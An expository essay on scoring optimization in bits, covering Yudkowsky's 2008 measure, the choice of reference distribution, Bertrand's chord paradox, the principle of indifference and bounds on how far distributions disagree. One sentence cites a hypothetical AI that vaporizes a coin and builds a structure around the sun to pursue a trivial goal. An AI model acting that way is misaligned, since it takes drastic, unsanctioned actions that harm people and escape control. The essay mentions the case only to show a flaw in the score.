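# Choosing the reference distribution when optimization is measured in bits

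## What is a bit of optimization, and what must be fixed before it can be counted?

An optimization process is anything that pushes the world toward some outcomes rather than others, such as natural selection or a chess program. People who study these processes in general, many because they worry about very capable AI, have wanted to measure how much optimization a result reflects without knowing how the process works inside. One proposal is to calculate how improbable it would be to do at least as well by chance, and to express the answer in bits, a unit from information theory.

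Saying how likely a result is "by chance" requires a probability distribution over outcomes, called the reference distribution. Different distributions give the same result different scores, and sometimes the difference is large. Philosophers argued about how to choose such distributions long before anyone wanted to measure optimization, and the question is still unsettled.

### The 2008 definition

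Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post about what it means to call something a powerful intelligence. If you think a mind is powerful and know something about what it wants, you should expect the world to end up high in its preferences, even when you can't foresee the steps. To turn this into a number, he needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without assigning amounts, and a measure on the outcome space, the set of all outcomes that count as possible. For a finite space, the measure can be a plain count. The number of bits is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the space that is at least as good as the outcome achieved.

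Suppose a system can end up in any of eight states, X0 to X7, and the optimizer prefers higher numbers. If it brings about X6, two of the eight states (X6 and X7) are at least as good as the result, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. X7 scores 3 bits, X4 scores 1 bit, and X0 scores 0 bits because all eight states are at least as good as X0. Each extra bit means a target half the size. The measure uses a logarithm because realistic targets are extremely small. Yudkowsky remarks that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times before you got a play as good as Shakespeare's.

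The unit comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where he credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 changes only the scale. The unit is then the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, so the best of eight states counts as 3 bits or 2.08 nats.

The terminology has changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky called the score "optimization power". Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, reserves "power" for optimization per unit of time, as in physics, and its glossary page *Optimization* uses "bits of optimization" for the amount.

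### What the ordering leaves out

A preference ordering ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. A utility function adds that information by assigning numbers to outcomes. The scale and zero point are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. The bit score does not depend on those gaps. If the step from X6 to X7 became a trillion times larger than the step from X5 to X6, X7 would still score 3 bits and X6 would still score 2.

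This matters when the optimizer only partly controls the result. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed averaging the score over the outcomes that the optimizer might produce. An optimizer that gets X7 half the time and X4 the other half then averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as one that gets X6 every time. If X7 is a trillion times more of an improvement than X6, the first optimizer surely did better, but an ordering of the outcomes isn't enough to determine that.

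The ordering must also be chosen independently of the result. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string. Under an ordering that ranks this string first, the result is worth 30 bits, and the same could be done for any other string. Yudkowsky raises this case and answers it with description length. He argues that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if stating the goal, and how well the thing pursues it, shortens the total description of events. For a string that nobody had reason to single out, stating the goal takes about 30 bits, which cancels the gain.

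### What the outcome space puts in

Suppose an agent must print a non-negative whole number, prefers small ones, and prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the score is log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, the same 0 scores about 66 bits, even though the task is no harder and the agent is no cleverer. The score rises only because there are more possible results worse than 0. A commenter on the 2008 post made the same complaint about search problems, arguing that compressing the human genome is probably the same job whether the candidate programs can be up to one gigabyte long or up to ten.

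Another commenter compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In one, the goal is a string in which no two neighbouring bits differ. In the other, it is a string that makes a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings meet the first goal (all zeros and all ones), so success scores 9,999,999 bits, and a few lines of code achieve it. The song scores less because far more strings make nice songs, yet most people would call it much harder. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He replies that the repetitive string really would be harder to hit for someone trying random strings against a black-box tester, and that it looks easy to us because we see the short program at once. That seems right, but he thereby concedes that the bits measure how rare a success is under the reference distribution, not how much effort it takes.

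The list of outcomes can also make a score look too small. A commenter observed that an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads can score about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its continued checking that the coin is gone. The score also depends on what counts as one episode. A machine that always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its single best state scores 3 bits for one run. If two runs count as one outcome, it has hit one combination in 64, which is 6 bits. This is reasonable for an amount of optimization, since independent achievements ought to sum, but running twice doesn't make the machine stronger.

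### Counting states, or asking what would have happened

Yudkowsky describes the measure on outcomes in two ways. In his definition, the simplest case is a count, which weights every state equally. He later explains the score as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization", relative to a prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities. He doesn't comment on the change, but the two descriptions agree only if every state would be equally likely without an optimizer.

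Often the states are not equally likely. Suppose the same eight-state system tends to get worse when left alone, so that X0 has probability 1/2, X1 has 1/4, and so on, halving each time until X6 and X7 have 1/128 each. The probability of an outcome at least as good as X6 is then 1/64, so X6 scores 6 bits instead of the 2 it got by counting, and X7 scores 7 bits instead of 3. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the system tends to improve by itself, X7 has probability 1/2 and scores 1 bit, while X6 scores about 0.4. The scores change even though the outcomes and their ordering stay the same.

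A count requires only a list of states, not knowledge of how the world behaves without the optimizer. Probabilities for an unoptimized world are harder to obtain, and it is not obvious what "without the optimizer" means for a world the optimizer has already shaped. But these probabilities allow the score to be used as evidence. If an outcome at least this good had one chance in a million without optimization, its occurrence is a reason to suspect an optimizer.

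A high score is a reason to suspect an optimizer, but it doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. One commenter on the post objected that the reasoning resembles the misuse of p-values in statistics, because the score groups the actual outcome with all better ones and leaves out what an optimizer would have done. If we know that any optimizer at work would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is right about evidence, but the score still describes how far up the ordering the result lies.

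People also use a different kind of reference distribution, mostly without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that when people judge a solution, anything a human would think of without effort already seems probable to them, so it earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard. That baseline includes a good deal of intelligence. Yudkowsky blamed this habit for much of the complaint, common in 2008, that AI had made no progress at all.

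To keep these baselines apart it helps to write the reference distribution into the formula. Call it p, and let x be the outcome achieved:

score(x) = −log₂ of the sum of p(x′) over all outcomes x′ at least as good as x.

The formula gives the count when p is uniform over a finite space, and the other description when p is the distribution of an unoptimized world. It also explains why the printer's score doubled. If p gives no probability to numbers longer than ten digits, allowing twenty digits doesn't change the score. The score doubled only because counting spreads probability over every number on the list. Counting bits therefore requires first fixing the outcome space, the preference ordering and the reference distribution. Dovetail's account also requires a probability measure over the space before bits can be counted.

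### Densities, entropy and divergence

Many outcomes lie on a continuous scale, where a single value usually has probability zero. For these outcomes we use a probability density, which gives probability per unit of the scale. The probability of a range is the area under the density over that range, so the sum in the formula becomes an integral.

A density that is flat over one variable may not be flat over another. Suppose a car takes between one and two hours to cover 100 kilometres, with the same density at every time in that range. Its average speed lies between 50 and 100 km/h, but the density at speed v is 100/v², which is four times as high at 50 as at 100, because a difference of 1 km/h corresponds to more minutes of travel near 50 km/h. This conversion is called a change of variable, and it multiplies the old density by the absolute value of the rate at which the old variable changes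 with the new one.

A change of variable, such as from travel time to speed, doesn't change a score in bits if we convert the distribution too, because each event keeps its probability. "An hour and a quarter or less" and "80 km/h or more" describe the same trips, with probability 1/4, so for someone who wants to arrive early, such a trip scores at least 2 bits either way. Choosing a flat density over speeds instead would introduce a new reference distribution, which could change the score.

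Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite set of outcomes, Shannon defines it as H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), the average of −log p(x). It is zero when one outcome is certain, and its maximum is log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits. The run-down system above has about 1.98 bits because it spends most of its time in a few low states.

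Yudkowsky links his score to entropy, and with equal weights the score is the reduction in entropy. The eight states have 3 bits of entropy before the optimizer acts. If we then learn only that the result is X6 or better, 1 bit remains, so the score is 2 bits. With unequal weights, this subtraction doesn't give the score. For the run-down system, it gives 0.98 bits, but the score is 6 bits.

The quantity that works for any reference distribution is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares two distributions q and p:

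D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the reference distribution p is the expected value, under q, of log2(q/p). It equals the optimization score when q is p restricted to the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and rescaled to sum to one. In the run-down system, q assigns 1/2 to each of X6 and X7, while p assigns 1/128 to each. The ratio is 64 for both outcomes, so the divergence is log2 64, or 6 bits.

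KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. From the run-down distribution to the uniform one it is about 1.02 bits, and in the other direction it is about 1.38 bits. A change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the divergence stays the same. The entropy of a single density generally changes, because there is no ratio in which the factor can cancel.

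So far we have scored outcomes, but an outcome can be due to luck. Where one knows the consequences of plans and has a utility function, Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan by how improbably high its expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. For an agent that acts in many situations, the natural thing to score is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reference distribution then describes behaviour instead of results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which uses uniformly random action as the reference.

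## Why can outcomes not simply be counted as equally likely?

Scoring an optimizer by counting states gives every state the same probability. This follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace built this idea into his definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that nothing leads us to expect one case more than another. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If the principle worked for every set of outcomes, nobody would have to choose a reference distribution.

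### Where the principle works

The principle works best for a finite set of cases that nothing distinguishes, such as the cards in a shuffled pack. A device that always deals the ace of spades hits one card in 52, which is 5.70 bits, and that figure is hard to dispute. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2024), in *Brentano’s Solution to Bertrand’s Paradox*, calls the principle a necessary truth. He argues that if you have no more reason to expect the king of hearts than the ace of spades, it makes no sense for the two cards to have different probabilities for you.

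We can also rename the cards without changing the answer we get by counting. If we number them from 1 to 52, there are still 52 cases with equal weight.

The rule already fails when the list of outcomes is endless. Suppose the agent that prints whole numbers and prefers small ones has no limit on digits. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to infinity if every number had the same positive probability, and to zero if every number had probability zero. One way out is to give up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an endless series of exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, notes that Bruno de Finetti thought nobody had justified this axiom, but Shackel worries that probability theory without it would be too poor. Giving it up wouldn't help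 with scoring anyway. Any finite set of numbers would have probability zero, and only finitely many numbers are as small as the one printed, so every result would score infinitely many bits.

### Several ways to divide the same outcomes

Suppose a device has to turn on two switches, and it always succeeds. Each switch can be on or off, which makes four combinations, so the score is 2 bits. But someone could also list the outcomes by how many switches are on, which makes three outcomes (none, one or two) and a score of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Both lists are complete, and neither counts anything twice.

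Giving "one on" twice the weight because it covers two combinations has the same problem, since the combinations can be divided too. If the lever on each switch has four notches, and three of them close the circuit, then nine of the sixteen pairs of notches turn on both switches. Counting those pairs as equally likely lowers the score to 0.83 bits. With real switches we could find out how often levers end up in each notch, but then we would be basing the weights on knowledge rather than the lack of it.

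Keynes knew about this difficulty and tried to repair the principle by allowing it only for alternatives that do not split into further alternatives of the same form. For a point on a line, he divided the line into segments of equal length and gave each the same probability. Frank Ramsey, in *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), objected that the same procedure applies just as well to a quantity as to its reciprocal.

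In his example, we know only that the density of a substance lies between 1 and 3. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of density, a density below 2 is as likely as one above 2. But we could instead use specific volume, the volume per unit of mass, which is 1 divided by the density and so lies between 1/3 and 1. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of specific volume, the midpoint is 2/3, so a density below 1.5 is as likely as one above 1.5. Both can be right only if the density is never between 1.5 and 2, and we have no reason to believe that. A process that aims for dense material and always reaches a density of exactly 2 therefore achieves 1 bit of optimization with equal weights over density, but 2 bits with equal weights over specific volume.

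### Bertrand's chords

Joseph Bertrand raised this kind of difficulty in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) reprints one of his simpler examples. A number chosen at random between 0 and 100 seems to have a probability of 1/2 of exceeding 50. But it exceeds 50 exactly when its square exceeds 2,500, and if the square is instead chosen at random between 0 and 10,000, the probability is 3/4. If a device is meant to produce a number above 50 and always does, it scores 1 bit by the first calculation and 0.42 bits by the second.

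Bertrand's best-known example is a question with three answers. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points of the circle) is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If the circle has radius 1, each side passes at a distance of 1/2 from the centre. Chords closer to the centre are longer, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes less than 1/2 from the centre.

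One way to draw the chord is to pick a radius in any direction, pick a point on it uniformly at random, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

Another way is to choose the chord's two endpoints, each uniformly around the circle. Wherever the first endpoint falls, we can turn the triangle so that one corner sits there. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first, which has probability 1/3.

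In Bertrand's remaining construction, we choose the chord's midpoint. Every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so we can pick a point uniformly over the area. The chord is long enough if its midpoint lies within 1/2 of the centre. That inner disc has a quarter of the area of the full one, so the probability is 1/4.

Suppose a device always succeeds at drawing chords longer than the side. Its score is 1, 1.58 or 2 bits, depending on the construction, although the chords and the goal are the same. A chord's length depends only on its distance from the centre, so we can compare the constructions by how they distribute that distance.

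| Chosen uniformly | Probability of a distance of at most t | Probability of a long enough chord | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | t | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Two endpoints | (2/π) arcsin t | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Midpoint | t² | 1/4 | 2 bits |

Choosing midpoints gives the highest score because it makes long chords rarest. A ring near the edge of the circle has more area than an equally wide ring near the centre, so most midpoints fall far from the centre, where chords are shorter. The effect is even larger for a device designed to produce chords that are nearly diameters.

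*Calcul des probabilités* offered three answers, but *The Principles of Probability* (2025) contains a proof that the principle of indifference requires only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle, and that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this. For example, suppose a machine draws a diameter with probability p and otherwise a chord of some fixed short length, always in a random direction. Rotating the circle doesn't change the distribution, and the probability of a long enough chord is p. By choosing p, we can give our device any score from zero bits upwards.

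### Cubes, wine and water

The problem with chords also arises in Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example, which involves much less geometry. Suppose a machine can make cubes with sides of any length up to 1, and larger cubes are better. The machine always makes cubes with sides of at least 0.9. To score it at that threshold, we ask how likely such a cube is by chance.

If every side length up to 1 is equally likely, a cube with a side of at least 0.9 has probability 0.1 and scores 3.32 bits. The same cube has a face area of at least 0.81 and a volume of at least 0.729. If area is uniform, the probability is 0.19 and the score is 2.40 bits, and if volume is uniform, they are 0.271 and 1.88 bits. Someone who knows nothing about the factory has no more reason to spread the probability evenly over sides than over areas or volumes.

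The finite precision of real measurements lets us count cubes, but it doesn't settle which outcomes to treat as equally likely. If we round the side down to a multiple of 0.1, there are ten possible readings for cubes smaller than 1, and one is good enough, which gives 3.32 bits. If we instead round the volume down to a multiple of 0.001, there are a thousand readings, and 271 are good enough, which again gives 1.88 bits. Finer steps don't remove the difference. Both counts are valid, but the choice of steps already determines which variable gets the uniform distribution.

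An example associated with Richard von Mises makes it harder to maintain that one of these variables is more natural than the others. We know only that a mixture contains at most three times as much wine as water, and at most three times as much water as wine. A device that always produces mixtures with at least twice as much wine as water scores 1.42 bits if the ratio of wine to water is uniform and 4 bits if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. These two ratios differ only in which liquid we mention first. We could treat the liquids alike by making either the proportion of wine in the mixture or the logarithm of the ratio uniform, but the first gives 2.58 bits and the second gives 2.44.

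### New labels for the same distribution

As with travel times and speeds, we get the same number of bits whether we describe a cube by its side or by its volume, as long as we convert the distribution along with the description.

Suppose we choose a uniform distribution over sides and then report volumes. Because the side is the cube root of the volume v, the density over volume is 1/(3v^(2/3)), which is higher for small volumes than for large ones. Integrating this density from 0.729 to 1 gives the probability of a volume of at least 0.729, which is 1 − ∛0.729 = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The score is still 3.32 bits. It falls to 1.88 bits only if we replace this density with a uniform one over volume.

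Renaming outcomes can change what "uniform" means. When we numbered the playing cards, equal weights gave the same distribution before and after, because each card was still a single outcome. But equal steps in side length are unequal steps in volume, so a uniform distribution over side length is not uniform over volume.

In *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018), Nicola Cufaro Petroni notes that people who take a number "at random" from a continuous range usually mean that it is uniformly distributed there, and that each of Bertrand's solutions to the chord problem assumes uniformity in a different pair of coordinates. Giulio D'Agostini, in *Bertrand `paradox' reloaded* (2015), doesn't think Bertrand's result should be called a paradox at all. He contrasts it with Bertrand Russell's barber, where the description contradicts itself.

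In *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox* (2012, later published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*), Gyenis and Rédei make this point precise. They use the Haar measure, which generalizes equal weights to infinite spaces with the right kind of symmetry. On a circle, for example, it gives arcs of equal length the same probability because we can rotate any such arc onto another. They then define "labelling invariance", which requires that if two of these spaces describe the same events under different labels, matching events have the same probability. Labelling invariance fails, and they interpret Bertrand's paradox as the proof. Sorin Bangu proposed in 2010 to block the paradox by requiring a relabelling to preserve randomness, but Gyenis and Rédei argue that this requirement can succeed only in trivial cases.

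Gyenis and Rédei insist that this failure doesn't mean that labels affect the probabilities of events, and they conclude that the paradox does not refute the principle of indifference. Their argument seems mathematically right, and it removes the apparent contradiction. But it saves the principle by letting it give a different answer for each labelled space, so anyone who wants a score must still specify which space to use. They also hold that no formulation of the principle could establish that the probabilities it gives are accurate descriptions or successful predictions.

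### Did Bertrand ask one question or several?

Bertrand thought his question was ill-posed because an instruction to choose "at random" from infinitely many cases doesn't tell us enough. Louis Marinoff developed a version of this answer in 1994, which Shackel's 2007 paper describes at length. Marinoff held that Bertrand's question could mean several different questions, depending on whether the procedure for generating the chord starts inside the circle, on it or outside it. He distinguished seven and allowed that there might be infinitely many. In his view, the principle of indifference gives a single answer once we know which question we are asking. If Marinoff is right about his seven questions, Bertrand went too far in denying that the principle applies to infinite sets at all.

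Van Fraassen raised an objection to this answer in 1989. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. If somebody first has to tell us which variable is uniform, we no longer need a principle for people who don't know. Shackel adds that Bertrand's question is a single one, just as asking how to get to the riverbank is one question even if there are several routes. The comparison isn't very convincing, since the routes all end at the same riverbank whereas the constructions give different probabilities, but van Fraassen's objection doesn't depend on it.

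This objection is less serious for someone who only wants to score a machine. We can say that the device scores 1.58 bits relative to random endpoints without believing in a probability for random chords in general. But the score then depends on the choice of random endpoints, which the list of outcomes doesn't determine.

*Calcul des probabilités* doesn't specify how the chord is drawn, and the procedure matters. Several later papers supply a physical one. *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies*, by Caputo and Buonocore, discusses throwing a needle onto the circle. The needle has a length, which isn't part of Bertrand's problem, so the length has to grow without limit to remove its effect. An earlier analysis of that limit gives 1/2. D'Agostini suggests that students who draw a chord by hand, without much thought, draw the typical ones that an image search finds.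 He also uses observed chords to infer which procedure produced them. That could give us a reference distribution with some evidence behind it, since in a hundred chords we would expect about 50, 33 or 25 long ones, depending on which of Bertrand's constructions was used. But telling these apart would take data, which the principle of indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

We could also be indifferent about the constructions themselves. If each of the three is equally likely to be the right one, the probability of a long chord is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, and the device scores 1.47 bits. But this answer depends on which constructions Bertrand happened to list, and adding a fourth would generally change it. For the infinitely many constructions that Marinoff allows, we would need a distribution over constructions, which is the problem we started with. Shackel calls this strategy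 meta-indifference and argues that it fails to rescue the principle.

*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), by Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, is more optimistic, claiming a unique solution provided that the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the level where the randomization happens. For the cube factory, this would mean finding out how the machine varies. If a saw cuts the cubes, we might start with their side lengths, and if the machine pours a varying amount of metal into adjustable moulds, we might start with their volumes. This is sensible advice, but following it requires already knowing a good deal about the process.

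### Attempts to rule answers out

If the question has one answer, some of Bertrand's constructions must be wrong. The philosopher Franz Brentano defended 1/4 in manuscripts from 1915 and 1917 that he never published. In Shackel's reconstruction, Brentano starts from the construction with random distances, which gives equally many long and short chords. He then imagines rotating the circle. The midpoint of an average short chord lies three quarters of the way out, and that of an average long chord one quarter, so the short chord's midpoint travels three times as far. Brentano therefore gives short chords three times the weight, which makes the ratio of long to short chords 1:3 and the probability of a long chord 1/4.

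Shackel replies that the same correction also applies to random endpoints. There it changes the ratio from 1:2 to 1:6, so the probability becomes 1/7 and our device would score 2.81 bits. Multiplying by distance travelled converts a uniform distribution over distances into a uniform distribution over area, but it doesn't justify making the distribution over area uniform.

Shackel thinks 1/4 is the one answer we can exclude, but his reason would exclude the other two as well. All the diameters of the circle share a single midpoint, the centre, and a single point has no area, so the midpoint construction gives the set of diameters probability zero. He finds this objectionable because there are infinitely many diameters and together they sweep out the whole disc. The other two constructions also give the diameters probability zero, because a uniformly chosen distance from the centre has probability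 zero of being exactly zero, and a second endpoint has probability zero of landing exactly opposite the first.

Edwin Jaynes (1973) argued that Bertrand's chord problem is well posed and that symmetry singles out one distribution. Alon Drory replied in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) that Jaynes's method also depends on how we select the chords.

More recent proposals haven't brought agreement. Richard Chechile, in the journal *Mathematics*, first settles which variable is primary, then restricts what may happen when we transform it into another, and reaches a unique answer that differs from the classic ones. *Yet Another Paradox Paper*, a preprint, appeals to a convention instead. When a mathematician asks for a number at random between 0 and 100, everybody understands that intervals of equal length are equally likely, and the preprint proposes using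 the standard measure on the surrounding space for chords too. That may well be what mathematicians mean by "at random", but it doesn't help much with the factory, because the convention doesn't determine whether a cube belongs to a space of lengths or a space of volumes.

### Rejecting the principle, or restricting it

Van Fraassen concluded that no principle of indifference, and no other purely logical rule, fixes probabilities uniquely. Shackel reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by examining what we need in order to apply the principle to a continuous set. We can't assign probability to the members one at a time, so we need a measure μ that defines which subsets have equal size. We can then give a subset A of the whole set X the probability μ(A)/μ(X). For numbers between 2 and 4, ordinary length seems an obvious choice of measure. The set of chords has no such natural measure, so we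 have to derive one by matching chords with points or angles, and there are infinitely many ways to do this.

The one escape Shackel allows is that there might be a natural measure on chords that we have failed to discover. In that case the principle would be true, but we couldn't use it to score a device. Yudkowsky's definition of optimization already requires a measure on the outcome space, so Shackel's argument doesn't refute the formula. It does undermine the hope that ignorance could supply the measure.

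Others want to keep the principle. In *On the Principle of Indifference*, Duncan (2024) defends the whole classical theory of probability against charges that it is circular, inconsistent, narrow in its application and dependent on unjustified empirical assumptions. Shackel has also moved some way towards keeping the principle. In his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he proposes a more general principle about evidence that limits where indifference applies.

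Roger White has argued that the trouble begins before anybody assigns a probability, and his argument applies to the cube factory. Suppose our evidence supports a side below 1/2 as well as a side above 1/2, and supports each eighth of the range of volumes as well as any other. A side below 1/2 is the same as a volume in the lowest eighth. So the second-lowest eighth has as much support as the lowest, which has as much support as the upper seven together. But the second-lowest eighth is one of those seven, and it can't be as well supported as the whole group while the other six remain possible. At least one of our judgments of equal support must therefore be mistaken, although we haven't yet used the principle of indifference. This is a good defence of the rule that equal support means equal probability, but we still don't know which judgment to give up, and the machine's score depends on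 that.

Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference to the variable that comes first in the order of explanation. If the side of a cube explains its volume, we make the side uniform and the machine scores 3.32 bits. If the amount of metal explains the side, we make the volume uniform and the machine scores 1.88 bits. Where the order of explanation is clear, this is better than picking a variable by taste. But we have to know something about how the cubes come about to use it, and even then it isn't obvious that the more basic variable should be uniform rather than clustered around a typical size.

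## How far apart can two reference distributions put the same result?

Bertrand's constructions gave the chord-drawing device 1, 1.58 or 2 bits, which is a small disagreement. If reasonable reference distributions always agreed to within a bit or two, we could pick any of them and ignore the differences. Some pairs do agree this closely, and there is a simple way to check whether a given pair does.

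### A limit on the disagreement

Take two reference distributions p and q over the same outcomes. Suppose there are positive numbers c and C such that, for every set A of outcomes,

c · p(A) ≤ q(A) ≤ C · p(A).

So q never gives a set more than C times, or less than c times, what p gives it. A score is minus the logarithm of the probability of one particular set, the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Taking logarithms therefore gives

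(score under p) − log₂ C ≤ (score under q) ≤ (score under p) + log₂(1/c).

The two constants don't depend on the result or the preference ordering, so the limit is the same for easy and hard goals. If the outcomes can be listed, we only need to compare the two distributions one outcome at a time, because an inequality that holds for the probability of each outcome also holds for sums of those probabilities.

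In the eight-state system from earlier, the run-down distribution gives X0 a probability of 1/2, four times its probability under counting. It gives X7 a probability of 1/128, a sixteenth of its probability under counting. The ratios for the other states fall in between, so C = 4 and c = 1/16. Switching from counting to the run-down distribution can therefore lower a score by at most 2 bits and raise it by at most 4. Both extremes occur, since X7 goes from 3 bits to 7 for an optimizer that prefers high numbers, and X0 goes from 3 bits to 1 for an optimizer that prefers low ones.

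We can't improve on this limit if any goal is allowed, because someone could want exactly the set with the most extreme ratio, and their ordering would put it at the top. For the same reason, the scores can differ by any amount if no finite C or positive c exists. The printers are an extreme case. A uniform distribution over numbers of up to ten digits gives probability zero to anything longer, so an agent that prefers large numbers and prints 10¹⁰, which has eleven digits, scores infinitely many bits. Under the uniform distribution over numbers of up to twenty digits, it scores almost nothing, because nearly all the numbers are larger.

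### Long chords and short chords

If we already know the ordering, we only need to compare the probabilities that the two distributions give to the sets at the top of it. The same two distributions can therefore be close for one goal and far apart for another.

Suppose a device draws only chords at least 99% as long as the diameter. In a circle of radius 1, a chord at distance t from the centre has half-length √(1 − t²), so these chords lie at most 0.141 from the centre. A random chord is this long with probability 0.141 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, (2/π) arcsin 0.141 = 0.090 if we choose its endpoints uniformly, and 0.141² = 0.020 if we choose its midpoint uniformly. The device therefore scores 2.83, 3.47 or 5.65 bits, depending on which of these reference distributions we use.

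The distance and endpoint scores never get much further apart than this. The endpoint probability divided by the distance probability is (2/π)(arcsin t)/t, which is 1 when we allow all chords and falls towards 2/π as we require chords closer to a diameter. The two scores therefore always differ by less than log₂(π/2), or about 0.65 bits. The midpoint probability is the square of the distance probability, so the midpoint score is always double the distance score, and the difference between them grows as the device improves.

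| Chosen uniformly | At least 99% of the diameter | At least 99.99% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 2.83 bits | 6.14 bits | 14.29 bits |
| Two endpoints | 3.47 bits | 6.80 bits | 7.30 bits |
| Midpoint | 5.65 bits | 12.29 bits | 13.29 bits |

The last column is for a device built to produce short chords instead. Here the distance and midpoint scores are never more than 1 bit apart, and the endpoint score is only about half of theirs. Random distances and random endpoints are therefore nearly interchangeable for long chords but not for short ones.

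Even a small limit on the difference in bits grows when we add up many results. A hundred independent chords at 99% of the diameter score 283 bits by distance and 347 by endpoints. The ratio between the two distributions for a hundred chords is the hundredth power of the ratio for one, so the limit rises from 0.65 bits to 65.

### What survives any choice

Under a single ordering, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whichever reference distribution is used. If y is better than x, the outcomes at least as good as y are a subset of those at least as good as x, so no distribution can give them a higher total probability. The two can score the same if the reference distribution gives no probability to x or to anything else worse than y.

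This only helps when the optimizers we compare have the same goal. Suppose one factory is designed to make large cubes and always makes sides of at least 0.9, while another is designed to make small cubes and always makes sides of at most 0.2. If side length is uniform, the first scores 3.32 bits and the second 2.32. If volume is uniform, the first scores 1.88 bits and the second 6.97, so the order reverses.

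It also helps only with single outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes (worst, middle and best), and one optimizer always gets the middle one while another gets the best half the time and the worst half the time. If we average the scores, the result depends on the reference distribution:

| Reference probabilities (worst, middle, best) | Always middle | Half best, half worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |
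| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.32 bits | 1.66 bits |

The gambler wins if the outcomes are equally likely. If the worst outcome usually happens, reliably avoiding it counts for more, and the steady optimizer wins. In general, the steady optimizer wins when the squared probability of "middle or best" is smaller than the probability of "best".

The ordering can't determine which of these is right, because it contains no amounts. The reference distribution supplies them. If we assign 0 to the worst outcome and any increasing numbers to the others, then give the set of outcomes at least as good as x a probability of 2 to the power of minus x's number, the scores will be those numbers. For example, to make the middle outcome worth 1 bit and the best worth 10, we set the probability of the best to 1/1,024, the middle to 511/1,024 and the worst to 1/2. So anyone who averages bits is in effect maximizing a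 utility function, and has chosen it by choosing the reference distribution. That seems a strange way to choose a utility function, unless the optimizer values outcomes according to their rarity.

A large enough lead survives a change of reference distribution. Switching from p to q changes each outcome's score by between −log₂ C and log₂(1/c), so it changes the gap between two averages by at most log₂(C/c). In the three-outcome example, C/c is 8, so this bound guarantees that a lead survives only if it exceeds 3 bits. But with three equally likely outcomes, no lead can exceed 1.58 bits.

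### Endless and continuous outcome spaces

No distribution gives every whole number the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, never 1. A uniform distribution on the whole line is impossible for the same reason, since we can divide the line into infinitely many pieces of equal length. Statisticians sometimes assign equal weights anyway on grounds of symmetry and call the result an improper distribution, but a finite target is then a zero fraction of an infinite total.

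A reference distribution over infinitely many outcomes can't give them all the same probability, so we have to choose how fast the probabilities fall. Suppose the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which halves at each step. The probability of n or more is then 1/2ⁿ, and an agent that prefers large numbers and prints 1,000 scores 1,000 bits. If n instead has probability 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), the probability of n or more is 1/(n + 1), and the same agent scores 9.97 bits. Both distributions give 0 a probability of 1/2, so an agent that prefers small numbers and prints 0 scores 1 bit under either.

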